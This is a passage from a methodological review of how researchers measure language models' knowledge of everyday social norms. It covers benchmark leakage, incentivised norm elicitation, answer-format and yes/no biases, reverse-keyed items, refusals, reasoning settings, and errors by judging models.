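The SNIC scenes are much closer to everyday conduct. In one, a person in a communal kitchen asks for "a mug" when one mug is clean and two contain old coffee. The person presumably means the clean one if they want a drink, but a dirty one if they are washing up. Abrams and colleagues wrote 120 scenes and asked nine or ten people about each. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object they expected won or tied for the most votes, which means that people favored a different object in more than half of the scenes. A program then swapped objects and settings to produce 9,000 variants, which nobody checked independently.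 The thousand variants about not serving food with decorative items come from two scenes and 17 human responses.

Even on the 51 retained scenes, people chose only the expected object in half of their 460 responses and chose it with others in another third. Eleven models each answered between 39% and 69% of the same scenes correctly, averaging 53%. The comparison is rough because people could tick several objects, but it suggests that the models' errors are less likely to come from ignorance of norms that everyone shares.

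Average accuracy on the 9,000 variants rose from 44% to 71% when the prompt included the list of norms, and GPT-4.1 reached 99.6%. Abrams and colleagues infer that models haven't learned the norms well but can follow them. Another explanation is that the list specified which of several sensible readings the researchers had in mind.

### Leakage of public items

Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, so a model may have seen a test item together with its answer. The school questions came from a public website, and both SNIC and the dataset by Yuan and colleagues are online. This doesn't prove that any model memorised the answers, but researchers who use public items need to consider the possibility.

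Leakage is harder to define for norms than for mathematics problems. A model may have learned a norm in the ordinary way, from thousands of complaints about passengers who don't give up their seats, or it may only recall the label of one particular test item. In the second case, its score will overstate how well it does on norms outside the list. Old datasets have also had more time to enter the training data of newer models, so leakage could be mistaken for progress.

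When Kiehne and colleagues deliberately trained their models on Moral Stories, agreement on norms from the same dataset rose by about five points. This gives a rough idea of how much exposure can matter, though accidental exposure might well have a smaller effect.

Yuan and colleagues shuffled the answer options, which would stop a model from doing well if it had memorised only the letter of the right answer, but not if it had memorised the text. A better check is to write new items of the same kind and compare scores on old and new ones. If a model does much worse on the new items, and people don't find them harder, leakage is a likely cause. Researchers can also keep some items private. Templates like those behind SNIC make it easy to generate new scenes, but a model trained on the old scenes may still do well on new ones because they follow the same pattern.

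### Paying people to guess what others think

Once researchers have chosen their items, they need people's judgments on them. They can ask each person whether they think an action is acceptable, but economists often use a game that Krupka and Weber introduced in 2013 instead. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025) reviews this method and its alternatives.

In the game, participants read about a situation and the actions open to someone in it. They rate each action as very socially inappropriate, socially inappropriate, socially appropriate or very socially appropriate. A participant earns money if the rating matches the most common one in the reference group, often the other people in the session. Because the game pays for matching rather than for personal opinions, participants try to choose the rating they expect from others. If they share a norm, it gives them an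 obvious rating to converge on. The researcher averages the ratings of each action to get a profile, which might show that participants rate pretending to be asleep on the bus as less appropriate than openly staying seated.

The results can differ from those of an opinion survey. Suppose 70 of 100 passengers privately don't mind when someone stays seated, but 80 of the 100 believe that most passengers do mind. A survey of personal opinions would show that staying seated is acceptable, while the game would show that it is inappropriate. The game's result is the norm as Görges and Nosenzo define it, and a visitor would need to know it to avoid dirty looks.

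An alternative method by Bicchieri and Xiao measures both people's private views and their beliefs about what others think. Participants first give their own opinion, then earn money for guessing how many others gave the same answer. This can reveal a gap between the two, but people may misreport their private views on sensitive topics.

Researchers can't pay a language model for its ratings, but this may not matter much. According to Charness and colleagues, several studies found that people rate actions in much the same way with and without payment, although most of these studies used a single game about sharing money. A researcher can therefore prompt a model to predict which rating most people in a given group would choose, and compare its answer with people's answers to the same question. This tests the model's knowledge of the norm. Comparing the model's *own* verdict with ratings from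 people who were predicting each other's answers would mix up knowledge of the norm with endorsement of it.

The game works best when there is one dominant norm. If ratings of an action split evenly between favourable and unfavourable, participants may be unsure what the norm is, or two subgroups may hold different norms. Charness and colleagues describe a method from Schmidt (2025) in which participants spread 100 tokens over the ratings of each action, which shows how uncertain each person is. The researcher also has to make the reference group clear. In earlier studies, participants with different social identities, such as Republicans and Democrats, drew on their own group's norms only when the experiment made that identity salient.

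### What the typical answer hides

Most of Social Chemistry 101 can't be used to study disagreement, but 400 of its rules have 50 annotators each. Galarnyk and colleagues compared these annotators, 100 people in all, with 11 models. The annotators had estimated what share of people would agree with each rule, choosing from five options ranging from "under 1%" to "over 90%". Like Krupka and Weber's question, this one is about other people's views.

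To compare the answers, Galarnyk and colleagues number the options from 0 to 4. If $h_i$ is the set of human answers to rule $i$ and $m_i$ is the model's answer, the distance for that rule is

$$d_i = \left|\,\mathrm{mode}(h_i) - m_i\,\right|,$$

where the mode is the most common human answer. The distance runs from 0 to 4, and the model's score is the average over rules. Unlike plain accuracy, this measure treats an answer one step from the typical human answer as better than one at the opposite end. The averages in the study lie between 0.42 and 2.56, depending on the model, the prompt and the source of the rules.

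The measure does not account for how many people share the typical answer. Suppose 46 of 50 annotators choose "over 90%" for one rule. For another, 18 choose "over 90%", 16 choose "50%" and 16 choose "5–25%". A model that answers "over 90%" for both rules has a distance of 0 on each, though most annotators gave a different answer on the second. Ties are a worse problem, because Galarnyk and colleagues use the mean instead of the mode when two answers are equally common. If 25 annotators choose "under 1%" and 25 choose "over 90%", the reference answer becomes "50%", which nobody chose.

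The annotators showed little agreement as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which was −0.032 for the people and between 0.109 and 0.155 for the models, depending on the prompt. Galarnyk and colleagues worry that models therefore leave out minority views. However, an alpha near zero means only that two people's answers to the same rule differ about as much as two answers picked at random from all the answers. This can happen when people disagree widely, but also when nearly all the rules are popular and get similar answers. The full spread of answers to each rule would show which explanation is right.

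A human baseline would also help. One could compute how far each annotator is from the typical answer of the others. If the average person were 0.9 steps away, a model at 0.42 would be more typical than most individuals. That would be impressive in one way, but it would also mean that the model doesn't represent the range of views in the group.

Galarnyk and colleagues then repeated the comparison for subgroups and concluded that models tend to align with younger, wealthier adults. The evidence for age is fairly consistent, since nine of the 11 models were closest to people aged 18 to 29 and the other two to people in their thirties. All 11 were also closest to people who had never married and had no children, but this may partly reflect age, because young adults are less likely to have married or had children. The evidence for income is weaker. Eight models were closest to people earning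 $75,000–100,000, but GPT-4o and two Gemini models were closest to people earning under $30,000.

These subgroups are also small. If 20 of the 100 annotators are in one income bracket, only about ten of them will have rated each rule, and one or two people can change the most common answer. All the annotators lived in the United States, so the study can't show whether the models are closer to young Americans than to young Indians.

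Missing answers can distort the comparison too. Two of the Llama models refused to answer more often than the others, usually on controversial topics such as sexual conduct or mental health. If a researcher drops the refusals, these models are tested on a less contested and easier set of items than the other models.

### Whether a few questions can represent a culture

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether researchers can safely infer, for example, that a model is aligned with Japanese culture because it matches Japanese opinion on a dozen questions. They used a 24-question survey that places countries on six dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, and has human results for 65 countries. They also had five models answer it, each in the role of people from 13 of those countries.

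Khan and colleagues grouped the countries by all six dimensions, then by every smaller set of dimensions. They compared each of the later groupings with the first using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they match no better than chance. With only a few dimensions, the index was close to its chance level for both people and models. It rose above 0.8 with most of the dimensions, but part of this rise is automatic, because larger sets share more dimensions with the full six.

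The result for small sets is more useful. If a country's position on individualism is a poor guide to which countries it resembles overall, even in human data, then a narrow list of questions is not enough for any model. Researchers also cannot simply keep the most informative dimensions, because these differ between the human data and the models' answers. Indulgence versus restraint did most to strengthen the groupings in the human data, but uncertainty avoidance did most in the models' answers. The six dimensions describe broad values, not norms about conduct, so the test is worth repeating with norms about, for example, greetings, meals and money.

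Small differences between societies are also easy to confuse with effects of the question format. In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues asked the models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that combines the World Values Survey with polls by the Pew Research Center. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the option's text instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of the options might therefore change which country a model seems closest to.

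Khan and colleagues also told models to answer as people from a particular country. The distance between models and people was 6.14 times the distance between people from different countries, or 1.94 times with an optimised prompt. They conclude that foreigners represent a country's people better than these models do. But if each country's answers are averages, as they appear to be, part of the gap is expected. Averages tend to lie near the middle of the scale, while a model picks one option per question. A single citizen who did the same would probably also be far from the national average.

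Averages in the middle can also mislead in the other direction. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' scores for all countries clustered near the middle of almost every dimension. A model that gives every country a 50 will look well aligned with a country whose survey score is 52 and badly aligned with one at 85, although its answers contain no information about either. The study therefore considers each error together with how far the model's answers for that country depart from the global average.

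The last experiment by Khan and colleagues shows how the answers a test offers can create a preference. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in one country and in another, and concluded that the model values lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries on a five-point scale that included "no preference", and GPT-4o chose that option for every pair. When they removed it, unequal preferences appeared. The neutral answers could be a habit from training, so they don't prove that the model is indifferent.

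Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because they feared that participants would converge on it for reasons unrelated to the norm. A researcher testing whether a model encodes any norm at all has more reason to include one, especially for trivial items. Without a neutral option, a model that encodes no norm about the colour of umbrellas will still give an answer that implies one.

### Varying the conditions of one rule

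A researcher can take one rule and systematically vary the conditions under which it applies, instead of asking about many norms once. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* does this by asking 21 models to judge a donor who helps or refuses to help a recipient. The prompts combine 240 ordered pairs of names, two actions by the donor, two prior reputations for the recipient, nine contexts such as needing money or food, and five phrasings, for a total of $240 \times 2 \times 2 \times 9 \times 5 = 43{,}200$ prompts.

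The result for each model is a list of four probabilities,

$$d = (d_{G,C},\; d_{G,D},\; d_{B,C},\; d_{B,D}).$$

The first subscript is the recipient's reputation, good or bad. The second is the donor's action, $C$ for helping and $D$ for refusing. For example, $d_{B,D}$ is the probability that the model calls a donor good for refusing to help someone with a bad reputation. Four well-known rules from the theory of cooperation correspond to these patterns:

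| Rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Stern-Judging | good | bad | bad | good |

All four rules give the same judgment when the recipient is good, and every model except Llama 2 7B agreed with them. Testing only cases with good recipients would therefore have shown almost no difference between the models. When the recipient was bad, most models fell between Image Score and Simple Standing, and newer and larger versions tended to be closer to Simple Standing. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed Image Score with Shunning, and Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule.

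These differences could affect how much people cooperate. The researchers simulated a population in which everyone adopts a model's judgments and successful strategies spread. When all members shared the same view of each person's reputation, people helped in about 96% of interactions under Stern-Judging, 75% under Simple Standing, 51% under Image Score and 24% under Shunning. When members held private opinions, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's approximate version of Stern-Judging fell almost to zero. The simulation assumes that people accept the model's judgments, which the researchers acknowledge has yet to be tested.

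Testing every combination of conditions also shows which irrelevant details affect a verdict. The names' apparent gender and region affected the models' judgments somewhat, and the context affected them more. Verdicts were less certain when the prompt said only that Liam needed help than when it said that Alice needed money to eat. Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts hardly varied, while Llama 3.3 70B's varied a lot with names, phrasing and context, even though their average came close to a textbook rule. An average of 0.5 could mean that a model's verdicts are unpredictable, or that it always approves in some contexts and never in others, so the researchers also calculated the four probabilities separately for each context and for different pairs of genders and regions.

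The study compares the models with theoretical rules, not people's judgments, so it can't show whose norm a model encodes. But the design would work with human judgments and for other norms. For the bus, a researcher could vary whether the standing passenger is old, whether the seated one looks tired, whether the seat is reserved and whether other passengers have offered theirs. These four conditions give 16 situations, few enough for people in two cities to rate all of them in Krupka and Weber's game. The models' verdicts could then show which conditions excuse the seated passenger, and the ratings could show which city's passengers would accept those excuses.

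## Ways of asking and the bias each introduces

A researcher with the 16 bus situations and two cities' ratings of them must still decide what form the model's answers should take. *QSTN* (2025), which presents a tool for giving questionnaires to language models, distinguishes three formats. Researchers can read the probabilities of the possible answers, make the model pick from fixed options, or let it write freely and classify the text afterwards.

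| Format | Models that allow it | What it assumes | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Any model whose probabilities are accessible, including base models | The verdict comes at the measured position, and one token stands for one option | A chatbot opens with some other word |
| Fixed options | Models that follow instructions | The options cover the verdicts the model would otherwise give | The model favours a word, a position or one end of the scale |
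| Free text | Models that answer questions | A reader can recover the verdict from the text | The reader, usually another model, makes mistakes |

### When the first word is not the answer

The word totals in the Moral Bias Probe belong to the first format. This format suits base models because, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains, they follow instructions too poorly for their written answers to be interpretable. It requires access to the probabilities, which rules out some commercial chatbots. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) adds a second requirement, that each option must have a token that identifies only that option. Krupka and Weber's ratings don't meet this requirement, because "very socially appropriate" and "very socially inappropriate" both begin with "very". Researchers can label the options with letters or score the probability of each option's whole text. According to a review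 in *GYROval* (2026), Shen and colleagues gave the World Values Survey to ten models and found a whole-text score the most robust of the methods they tried.

The main problem with chatbots is that they may not begin their reply with the answer. Suppose a researcher asks whether staying seated is (A) acceptable or (B) unacceptable, and the model gives "A" a 5% probability of being the first word, "B" 2% and "It" 80%. A program that compares only the two letters records "acceptable", even though the full reply might be "It would be kinder to stand up, so B."

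*My Answer is C* (2024) used questions from American opinion polls and reports that the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models do not match their written answers. One remedy is to supply the words "My answer is" and measure the next token. Another is to restrict the model's vocabulary to the answer options. Both make the measured token more likely to be an answer, but they also prevent the model from hedging or declining to answer.

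Those tests used older models. For *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight recent models in six languages. The models judged up to 105 short stories about acceptable, contested and wrong conduct, 16 of them about social norms. In one condition, the model had to begin its sentence with "yes" or "no". The researchers then classified each reply in two ways, by applying a fixed rule to the opening word and by asking another model to judge the whole sentence. The two results differed for 3.3% of replies to plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", but for 31.3% of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"

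When the models had to start their sentences with "yes" or "no", the full sentences gave verdicts on the stories that correlated at 0.94 with those from sentences written without that requirement. The problem was the opening word, because "yes" after a negative question can affirm either side. When an English question began "Don't you think", "yes" affirmed the positive statement in 99% of usable replies. When it began "Do you not agree" or "Do you not oppose", the figure was 22%. For one Japanese question, three models mostly used "yes" in one sense and three others in the opposite sense. Counting the yeses would have made this difference in answering conventions look like a difference in norms. Huang and colleagues read the word each model wrote, but the word's probability at the same position would be just as ambiguous.

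### Pulls toward a word, a position or a verdict

Fixed options work with almost any chatbot, and researchers can put the same options to people. But the options have effects of their own. To measure one of them, Huang and colleagues asked about each story in opposite wordings, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" Let $q_1$ be the share of answers that condemn Finn under the first wording, where this takes a "yes", and $q_2$ the share under the second, where it takes a "no". The model's judgment $s$ and its bias $b$ are then

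$$s = \frac{q_1 + q_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{q_1 - q_2}{2}.$$

If a model condemns Finn in 59% of its answers to the first question and 81% of its answers to the second, its judgment is 70% and its bias is −11 percentage points, where the minus sign indicates a preference for "no". The average bias in the study was 11 points toward "no", and all 48 combinations of model and language were biased in that direction. When the models chose between lettered statements, they also slightly preferred the second statement and the one that repeated the evaluative word in the question. Swapping the order of the options removes only the preference for the second statement.

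In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated such effects using 1.35 million trials in which ten models judged 20 moral dilemmas. The trials varied whether the question asked if the model approved or opposed, whether "yes" or "no" came first, and whether the options used these words or neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.70 toward the word "no" and 0.21 toward whichever option came last.

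Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias between "yes" and "no", but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 toward whichever option affirmed the question. So researchers cannot correct scores in one format by subtracting the bias they measured in another.

These biases were strongest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. When it had a firm view, it gave the same verdict in every version of the question. A list of uncontroversial norms can therefore make a strongly biased model look unbiased until someone adds contested norms.

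Fixed options can also hide how often a model would not take a side. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "Equal preference" or "Depends" when asked about their preferences, and they did so in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. In the study by Huang and colleagues, about 99% of yes/no and lettered replies took a side, compared with 85% of free sentences.

Earlier research disagrees about how much these effects distort the results. *GYROval* recounts that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found survey answers looked nearly random after they corrected for order and labels, while Kabir and colleagues found that effects of cultural alignment grew stronger once models could answer freely. A newer study by Huang and colleagues is more reassuring. Verdicts from lettered statements, averaged over both wordings and both orders, correlated at 0.92 with verdicts from free sentences.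 The two formats therefore rank the stories similarly, though one could still produce more condemnation overall.

### A norm and its reverse-keyed twin

Psychologists have long used reverse-keyed items to detect response bias in questionnaires. An item about the seat norm might read, "It is wrong for a young passenger to stay seated while an elderly one stands." The reverse-keyed version would read, "It is all right for a young passenger to stay seated while an elderly one stands." A respondent who holds the norm agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while one who tends to agree with everything agrees with both.

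Pairs of statements with opposite meanings are hard to write. "It is kind to offer the seat" and "It is all right to stay seated" are not opposites, because many people consider the offer kind but optional. Adding "not" to the original statement creates a different problem, since models handle negation unreliably.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use a simple model of how an answer comes about. The answer $x_{ij}$ of respondent $i$ to item $j$ is

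$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale and $\theta_i$ is the trait the items are meant to measure, which for a norm would be how strongly the respondent endorses it. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse-keyed items. The response bias $b_i$ shifts all answers the same way, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise.

Averaged over many items, the noise mostly cancels. The mean answer is then $\bar R_f = \theta + b$ on forward items and $\bar R_r = 2m - \theta + b$ on reverse-keyed ones. Solving for the two unknowns gives

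$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{\bar R_f - \bar R_r}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{\bar R_f + \bar R_r}{2} - m.$$

Suppose a model answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so that the midpoint is 3. Its mean is 4.2 on forward items and 3.6 on reverse-keyed items. Then

$$\hat\theta = 3 + \frac{4.2 - 3.6}{2} = 3.3, \qquad \hat b = \frac{4.2 + 3.6}{2} - 3 = +0.9.$$

The model barely leans toward the norms but has a strong tendency to agree with statements. As a result, it scores 4.2 on the forward items alone, which looks like clear endorsement, and 2.4 on the reverse-keyed items alone, flipped so that a high score means endorsement, which looks like mild rejection.

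The equation ignores the scale's upper limit, which can distort results for norms that nearly everyone accepts. Under the equation, a model with a trait of 4.9 and a bias of 0.9 would average 5.8 on forward items, but the scale stops at 5. If it averaged 5 on those items and 2.0 on the reverse-keyed items, the formulas would return a trait of 4.5 and a bias of 0.5, both too low.

### Response bias in 56 models

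Meyer and colleagues tested 56 instruction-tuned models. Ten were proprietary, and the other 46 had public weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models a 300-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits that 20,993 people had already taken. They also used 24 measures of risk-taking, including choices between lotteries, that 1,507 people had already completed. They presented each item in a fresh conversation.

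The analysis relies on the correlation between respondents' forward and reverse means. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, so the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means rise together. With $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ as the variances of trait and bias, and $\rho$ as the correlation, the share of variation due to bias is

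$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}.$$

Across the five traits, bias explained 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% between models. On neuroticism, for example, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias explained 9% of the variation between people and 84% between models.

Five models gave the same number for every item, but leaving them out did not turn any of the correlations negative. Some models leaned toward the low end of the scale, so the bias was not simply a habit of agreeing. Larger models had slightly less bias, though the trend was not statistically significant. The proprietary models did better, with about as much bias as a typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice as much on openness and extraversion.

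Bias can also make a bad test look reliable. Psychologists often judge a scale by whether its items correlate with each other. On tests with almost no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, which suggests that the items measure a coherent trait. On balanced tests, the correlation fell to about zero. The pattern was the same when the researchers read token probabilities instead of written answers, so switching to that format does not avoid the problem.

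### Whether the finding carries over to norms

Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk-taking, and say that other domains remain to be tested. Many of their items, such as "I like to go to parties", fit a language model badly. A model doesn't need a body or a social life to answer whether passengers should give up their seats, so the content of that question may well influence the answer more.

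Bias can also account for most of the variation between models when all of them clearly endorse a norm. Suppose ten models strongly endorse the seat norm, with traits that vary around 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while their biases vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variances are 0.01 and 0.09, so bias explains 90% of the variation between models. Forward items would then be useless for ranking the models but adequate for finding out whether they hold the norm. The personality results can't be explained this way, because most models' estimated traits were close to the midpoint, but this situation could easily arise with norms that developers train all chatbots to respect.

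Sha, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, present what looks like contrary evidence. They gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times in Chinese and five times in English. The questionnaires covered personality, moral foundations, utilitarian judgment, excuses for wrongdoing and support for social hierarchy. A classifier trained on four rounds of answers identified the model behind the answers in the remaining round with 81–83% accuracy, against 11% by chance. When the researchers trained it in one language and tested it in the other, the best accuracy was between 73% and 78%.

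The classifier's accuracy shows that the models differ in some stable way, but not what the difference is. Meyer and colleagues found that response bias is stable within a model, especially between similar questionnaires, so a classifier could recognise a model by its tendency to choose high numbers. Sha and colleagues found high scores for concern for others and low scores for dominance and sadism, which a uniform preference for high numbers can't easily explain. But most of the models had this pattern, so it doesn't show that the differences between them come from their values.

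The multilingual study by Huang and colleagues is stronger evidence because it averages each judgment over opposite wordings, which removes most of the bias. The researchers then subtracted the models' average verdict on each story in each language, which left only each model's differences from the others. In 39 of 48 cases, a model's differences in one language most closely matched the same model's differences in another language, compared with about five expected by chance. So at least some differences between models in moral judgment are not due to response bias.

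Huang's dilemmas suggest the same. When models rated actions on numerical scales instead of answering yes or no, their judgments were usually similar across differently worded versions, and the dilemmas kept much the same order. But every model setting tested had at least one measurable bias in its forced choices. Response bias seems to carry over to norms but to be less dominant there than in personality tests, at least in recent large models. Most of the 56 models in the study by Meyer and colleagues were smaller, which may explain part of the difference. Settling this would require testing a large and varied panel of models on a long list of everyday norms, each paired with a reverse-keyed version.

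Each norm needs its own twin because a model's average bias on a few norms can't safely be subtracted from its answers to all the others. Huang's results suggest that the bias grows as a model nears indecision, so a uniform correction would be too large for clear norms and too small for contested ones.

### Refusals and other missing verdicts

A model may also give no verdict. Sha and colleagues repeated the question if the model refused to answer or if its reply was empty or didn't match any option. They made up to five attempts in all and kept the first valid answer, but 13.3% of items still had none. This share ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and every model left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese.

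The retries hide many refusals. If a model declines half the time and its attempts are independent, all five attempts will fail in only about 3% of cases ($0.5^5$). The study also limited replies to 32 tokens, so a model that began with an explanation may have been cut off before naming an option. Researchers should report how many first attempts failed and why.

Missing answers varied systematically with the topic and the model. Models left more than a fifth of the items about loyalty and purity unanswered, but very few of those about dominance, sadism and excuses for wrongdoing. Classifiers identified the model from its pattern of missing answers alone 67–78% of the time.

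Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 norms and agrees with the reference group on 76 of them. Its agreement is 95% on the norms it answered. Its agreement on all 100 could be anywhere from 76%, if it would have disagreed on the other 20, to 96%, if it would have agreed on them all. If another model answers all 100 and agrees on 90, we can't tell which model agrees with the group more often.

"It depends" is different from a refusal. It may be the best answer about the bus passenger, especially if the model adds that the passenger could be ill. In his free-text condition, Huang recorded noncommittal replies separately from refusals, and this distinction is just as useful for assessing norms.

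### Whether reasoning is switched on

Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. When they do, researchers can learn little about the verdict from the probability of the first token, because that token belongs to the reasoning. They have to let the model finish and then measure its answer, which may depend on the reasoning it produced that time.

Reasoning often reduces response bias, but not reliably. In Huang's experiments, it cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes/no bias by 0.70 from an initial 0.91. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost stopped favoring the option in a certain position but still favored a certain word. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning setting hardly changed its yes/no bias but reduced its bias toward affirmative options under neutral labels from 0.42 to 0.22, an effect that a researcher who looked only at the yes/no answers would miss.

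The reasoning setting is also an unreliable measure of how much a model reasoned. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99% of calls, and GPT-5.6 Luna produced none on about 60%. A study that reports "low reasoning" should also report how many reasoning tokens the model used. Sha and colleagues left reasoning off, so their results may not describe the verdicts people see when they use these models with reasoning on.

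### Comparing free advice

People describe a problem to a chatbot and ask what to do, and few ask it to rate conduct from 1 to 5. In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on questions of this kind, using 3,023 dilemmas from *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme on which usually three guests advise listeners about their families, neighbours and workplaces. Each model received only the dilemma in Danish and a question such as "What should I do?"

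The language model gpt-oss-120b extracted the suggestions from each response and from the panel's discussion, and recorded whether the speaker advised or discouraged each one. Gemma 3 27B then matched suggestions that involved the same actions in the same order, under the same conditions and with the same people.

In one dilemma, a man's wife wears headphones almost constantly, even when the family is together. The following responses are invented.

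| Suggestion | Panel | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her that you miss her company | advises | advises |
| Agree on evenings without headphones | advises | advises |
| Ask her to take them off when the children are there | advises | discourages |
| Hide the headphones | discourages | – |
| Listen to a podcast together | – | advises |
| Ask her why she listens so much | – | advises |
| See a couples' counsellor | – | advises |

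The panel made four suggestions and the model six. Three of them match, of which two agree and one conflicts. Let $A$ be the number of matches that agree, $C$ the number that conflict, and $n_p$ and $n_m$ the numbers of suggestions made by the panel and the model. The two measures are stated agreement accuracy (SAA) and explicit agreement accuracy (EAA):

$$\text{SAA} = \frac{A}{n_p + n_m} = \frac{2}{4 + 6} = 0.20, \qquad \text{EAA} = \frac{A}{A + C} = \frac{2}{2 + 1} \approx 0.67.$$

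SAA falls when either side makes suggestions that the other doesn't mention, while EAA ignores those suggestions. The overall score is the average of SAA and EAA, here 0.43.

This score can understate agreement. If the model repeated the panel's four suggestions exactly, SAA would be only $4/(4+4) = 0.5$, so the average would be 0.75 despite perfect agreement. The score also depends on how many suggestions the model makes. Without its last three suggestions, the model in the example would have an SAA of 0.29 and an average of 0.48, although its views on the shared suggestions would be the same.

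Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, scored highest at 0.568. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.516 and 0.522, too close to rank. Odin Large, from a Danish company, scored lowest at 0.484. Agreement with the panel was higher on topics such as noisy neighbours and shared housing.

Kostiuk and colleagues observe that Mistral Small gave shorter and vaguer recommendations than the larger Mistral model, and suggest that these match human advice better. But Mistral Small's lead of 0.046 over the next model is about the same as the gain from cutting three suggestions in the example. Comparing the models again with a fixed number of suggestions per response would be useful.

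The method is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, but it measures agreement about what to do, which depends only partly on norms. The panel and the model may both think the wife is being rude but disagree about whether raising the matter will help. The comparison may also be biased, because radio guests may avoid saying unpopular things and producers may pick entertaining dilemmas.

### Errors of judging models

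Identifying a model's decision from free text is fairly easy when the model has to choose between two actions. In Huang's experiment, judging models from two families classified more than 23,000 free-text decisions. Their labels matched for 99.3% of the decisions and otherwise differed only on whether the text committed to an action at all.

In the multilingual study, readers fluent in the languages agreed with the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, on 95.5% of 400 replies. Agreement between judges doesn't prove they are right, since they may share a mistake. When the judge's reading of a reply to a plain question conflicted with the reply's opening word, stronger judging settings matched the word about half the time, so some of the 3.3% disagreement reported earlier must come from the judge.

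Open advice gives a judge many more chances to err. In the Danish study, an annotator checked 859 extracted suggestions and found 108 problems, about one for every eight, including duplicates and jokes taken seriously. The researchers then used the same model to clean up the extractions. In the matching step, annotators found problems in 4.2% of 1,095 pairs.

Errors also arose earlier, when a model wrote out each dilemma from the transcript. Annotators found problems in about a quarter of 300 dilemmas, most often a missing detail that would have changed their advice. The panel had heard the whole story, so some of its apparent disagreements with the models may be due to these missing details.

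Errors that affect all models equally lower the scores but mostly preserve the ranking. Errors that depend on a model's style can reverse it, for example if a judge matches short, general suggestions more readily than long ones with several conditions. A judge may also favour its own phrasing. Gemma 3 27B was both the judge and one of the ranked models in the Danish study, as was Claude Sonnet 5 in the multilingual study. Kostiuk and colleagues tried to limit this bias by reducing the suggestions to plain action phrases, but they acknowledge that some may remain, and they did not compare the final scores with people's judgments of how well two responses agree. The safest check is to have people label a separate sample of responses from each model, because a low overall error rate can hide regular errors on one model.

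## Which changes of wording and context should change the verdict

A count of changed verdicts means little until the researcher has decided which changes to the prompt ought to matter. Suppose a model condemns a passenger for keeping his seat, then excuses him when a researcher rewrites the item. If the rewrite only replaced "stayed seated" with "remained seated", the probe has a problem, but if it added that the passenger had a broken leg, the model has probably applied the norm correctly.

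### Rewordings, irrelevant additions and changes of circumstance

A *rewording* changes a prompt's punctuation, phrasing, order of answer options or other aspects of its form without changing its meaning. An *irrelevant addition* introduces a fact that has no bearing on the norm. A *change of circumstance* alters a fact that is relevant to the norm.

| Change | Example for the seat norm | What a sound probe expects |
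|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Remained seated" replaces "stayed seated" | The same verdict |
| Irrelevant addition | It was raining | The same verdict |
| Change of circumstance | The seated passenger has a broken leg | The verdict may change, in a direction that people would predict |

A model may give different verdicts on the same prompt because its answers are partly random. Researchers therefore need to run the unchanged prompt several times and check whether verdicts vary more between versions of the prompt than between runs of the unchanged one.

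A probe should include changes of circumstance because a verdict can be stable without reflecting a norm. If the verdict against the passenger stays the same when half the seats on the bus are empty, it doesn't depend on the conditions under which the norm applies.

Which facts are irrelevant depends on the norm. Rain doesn't affect whether a passenger should give up a seat, but it does affect whether a guest should take off her shoes at the door. Groups also disagree about what excuses a breach. Passengers in one city may think that a nurse coming off a night shift can stay seated, while passengers in another expect her to stand like anyone else. The researcher therefore has to ask the reference group which circumstances matter.

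### Remorse, point of view and other hard cases

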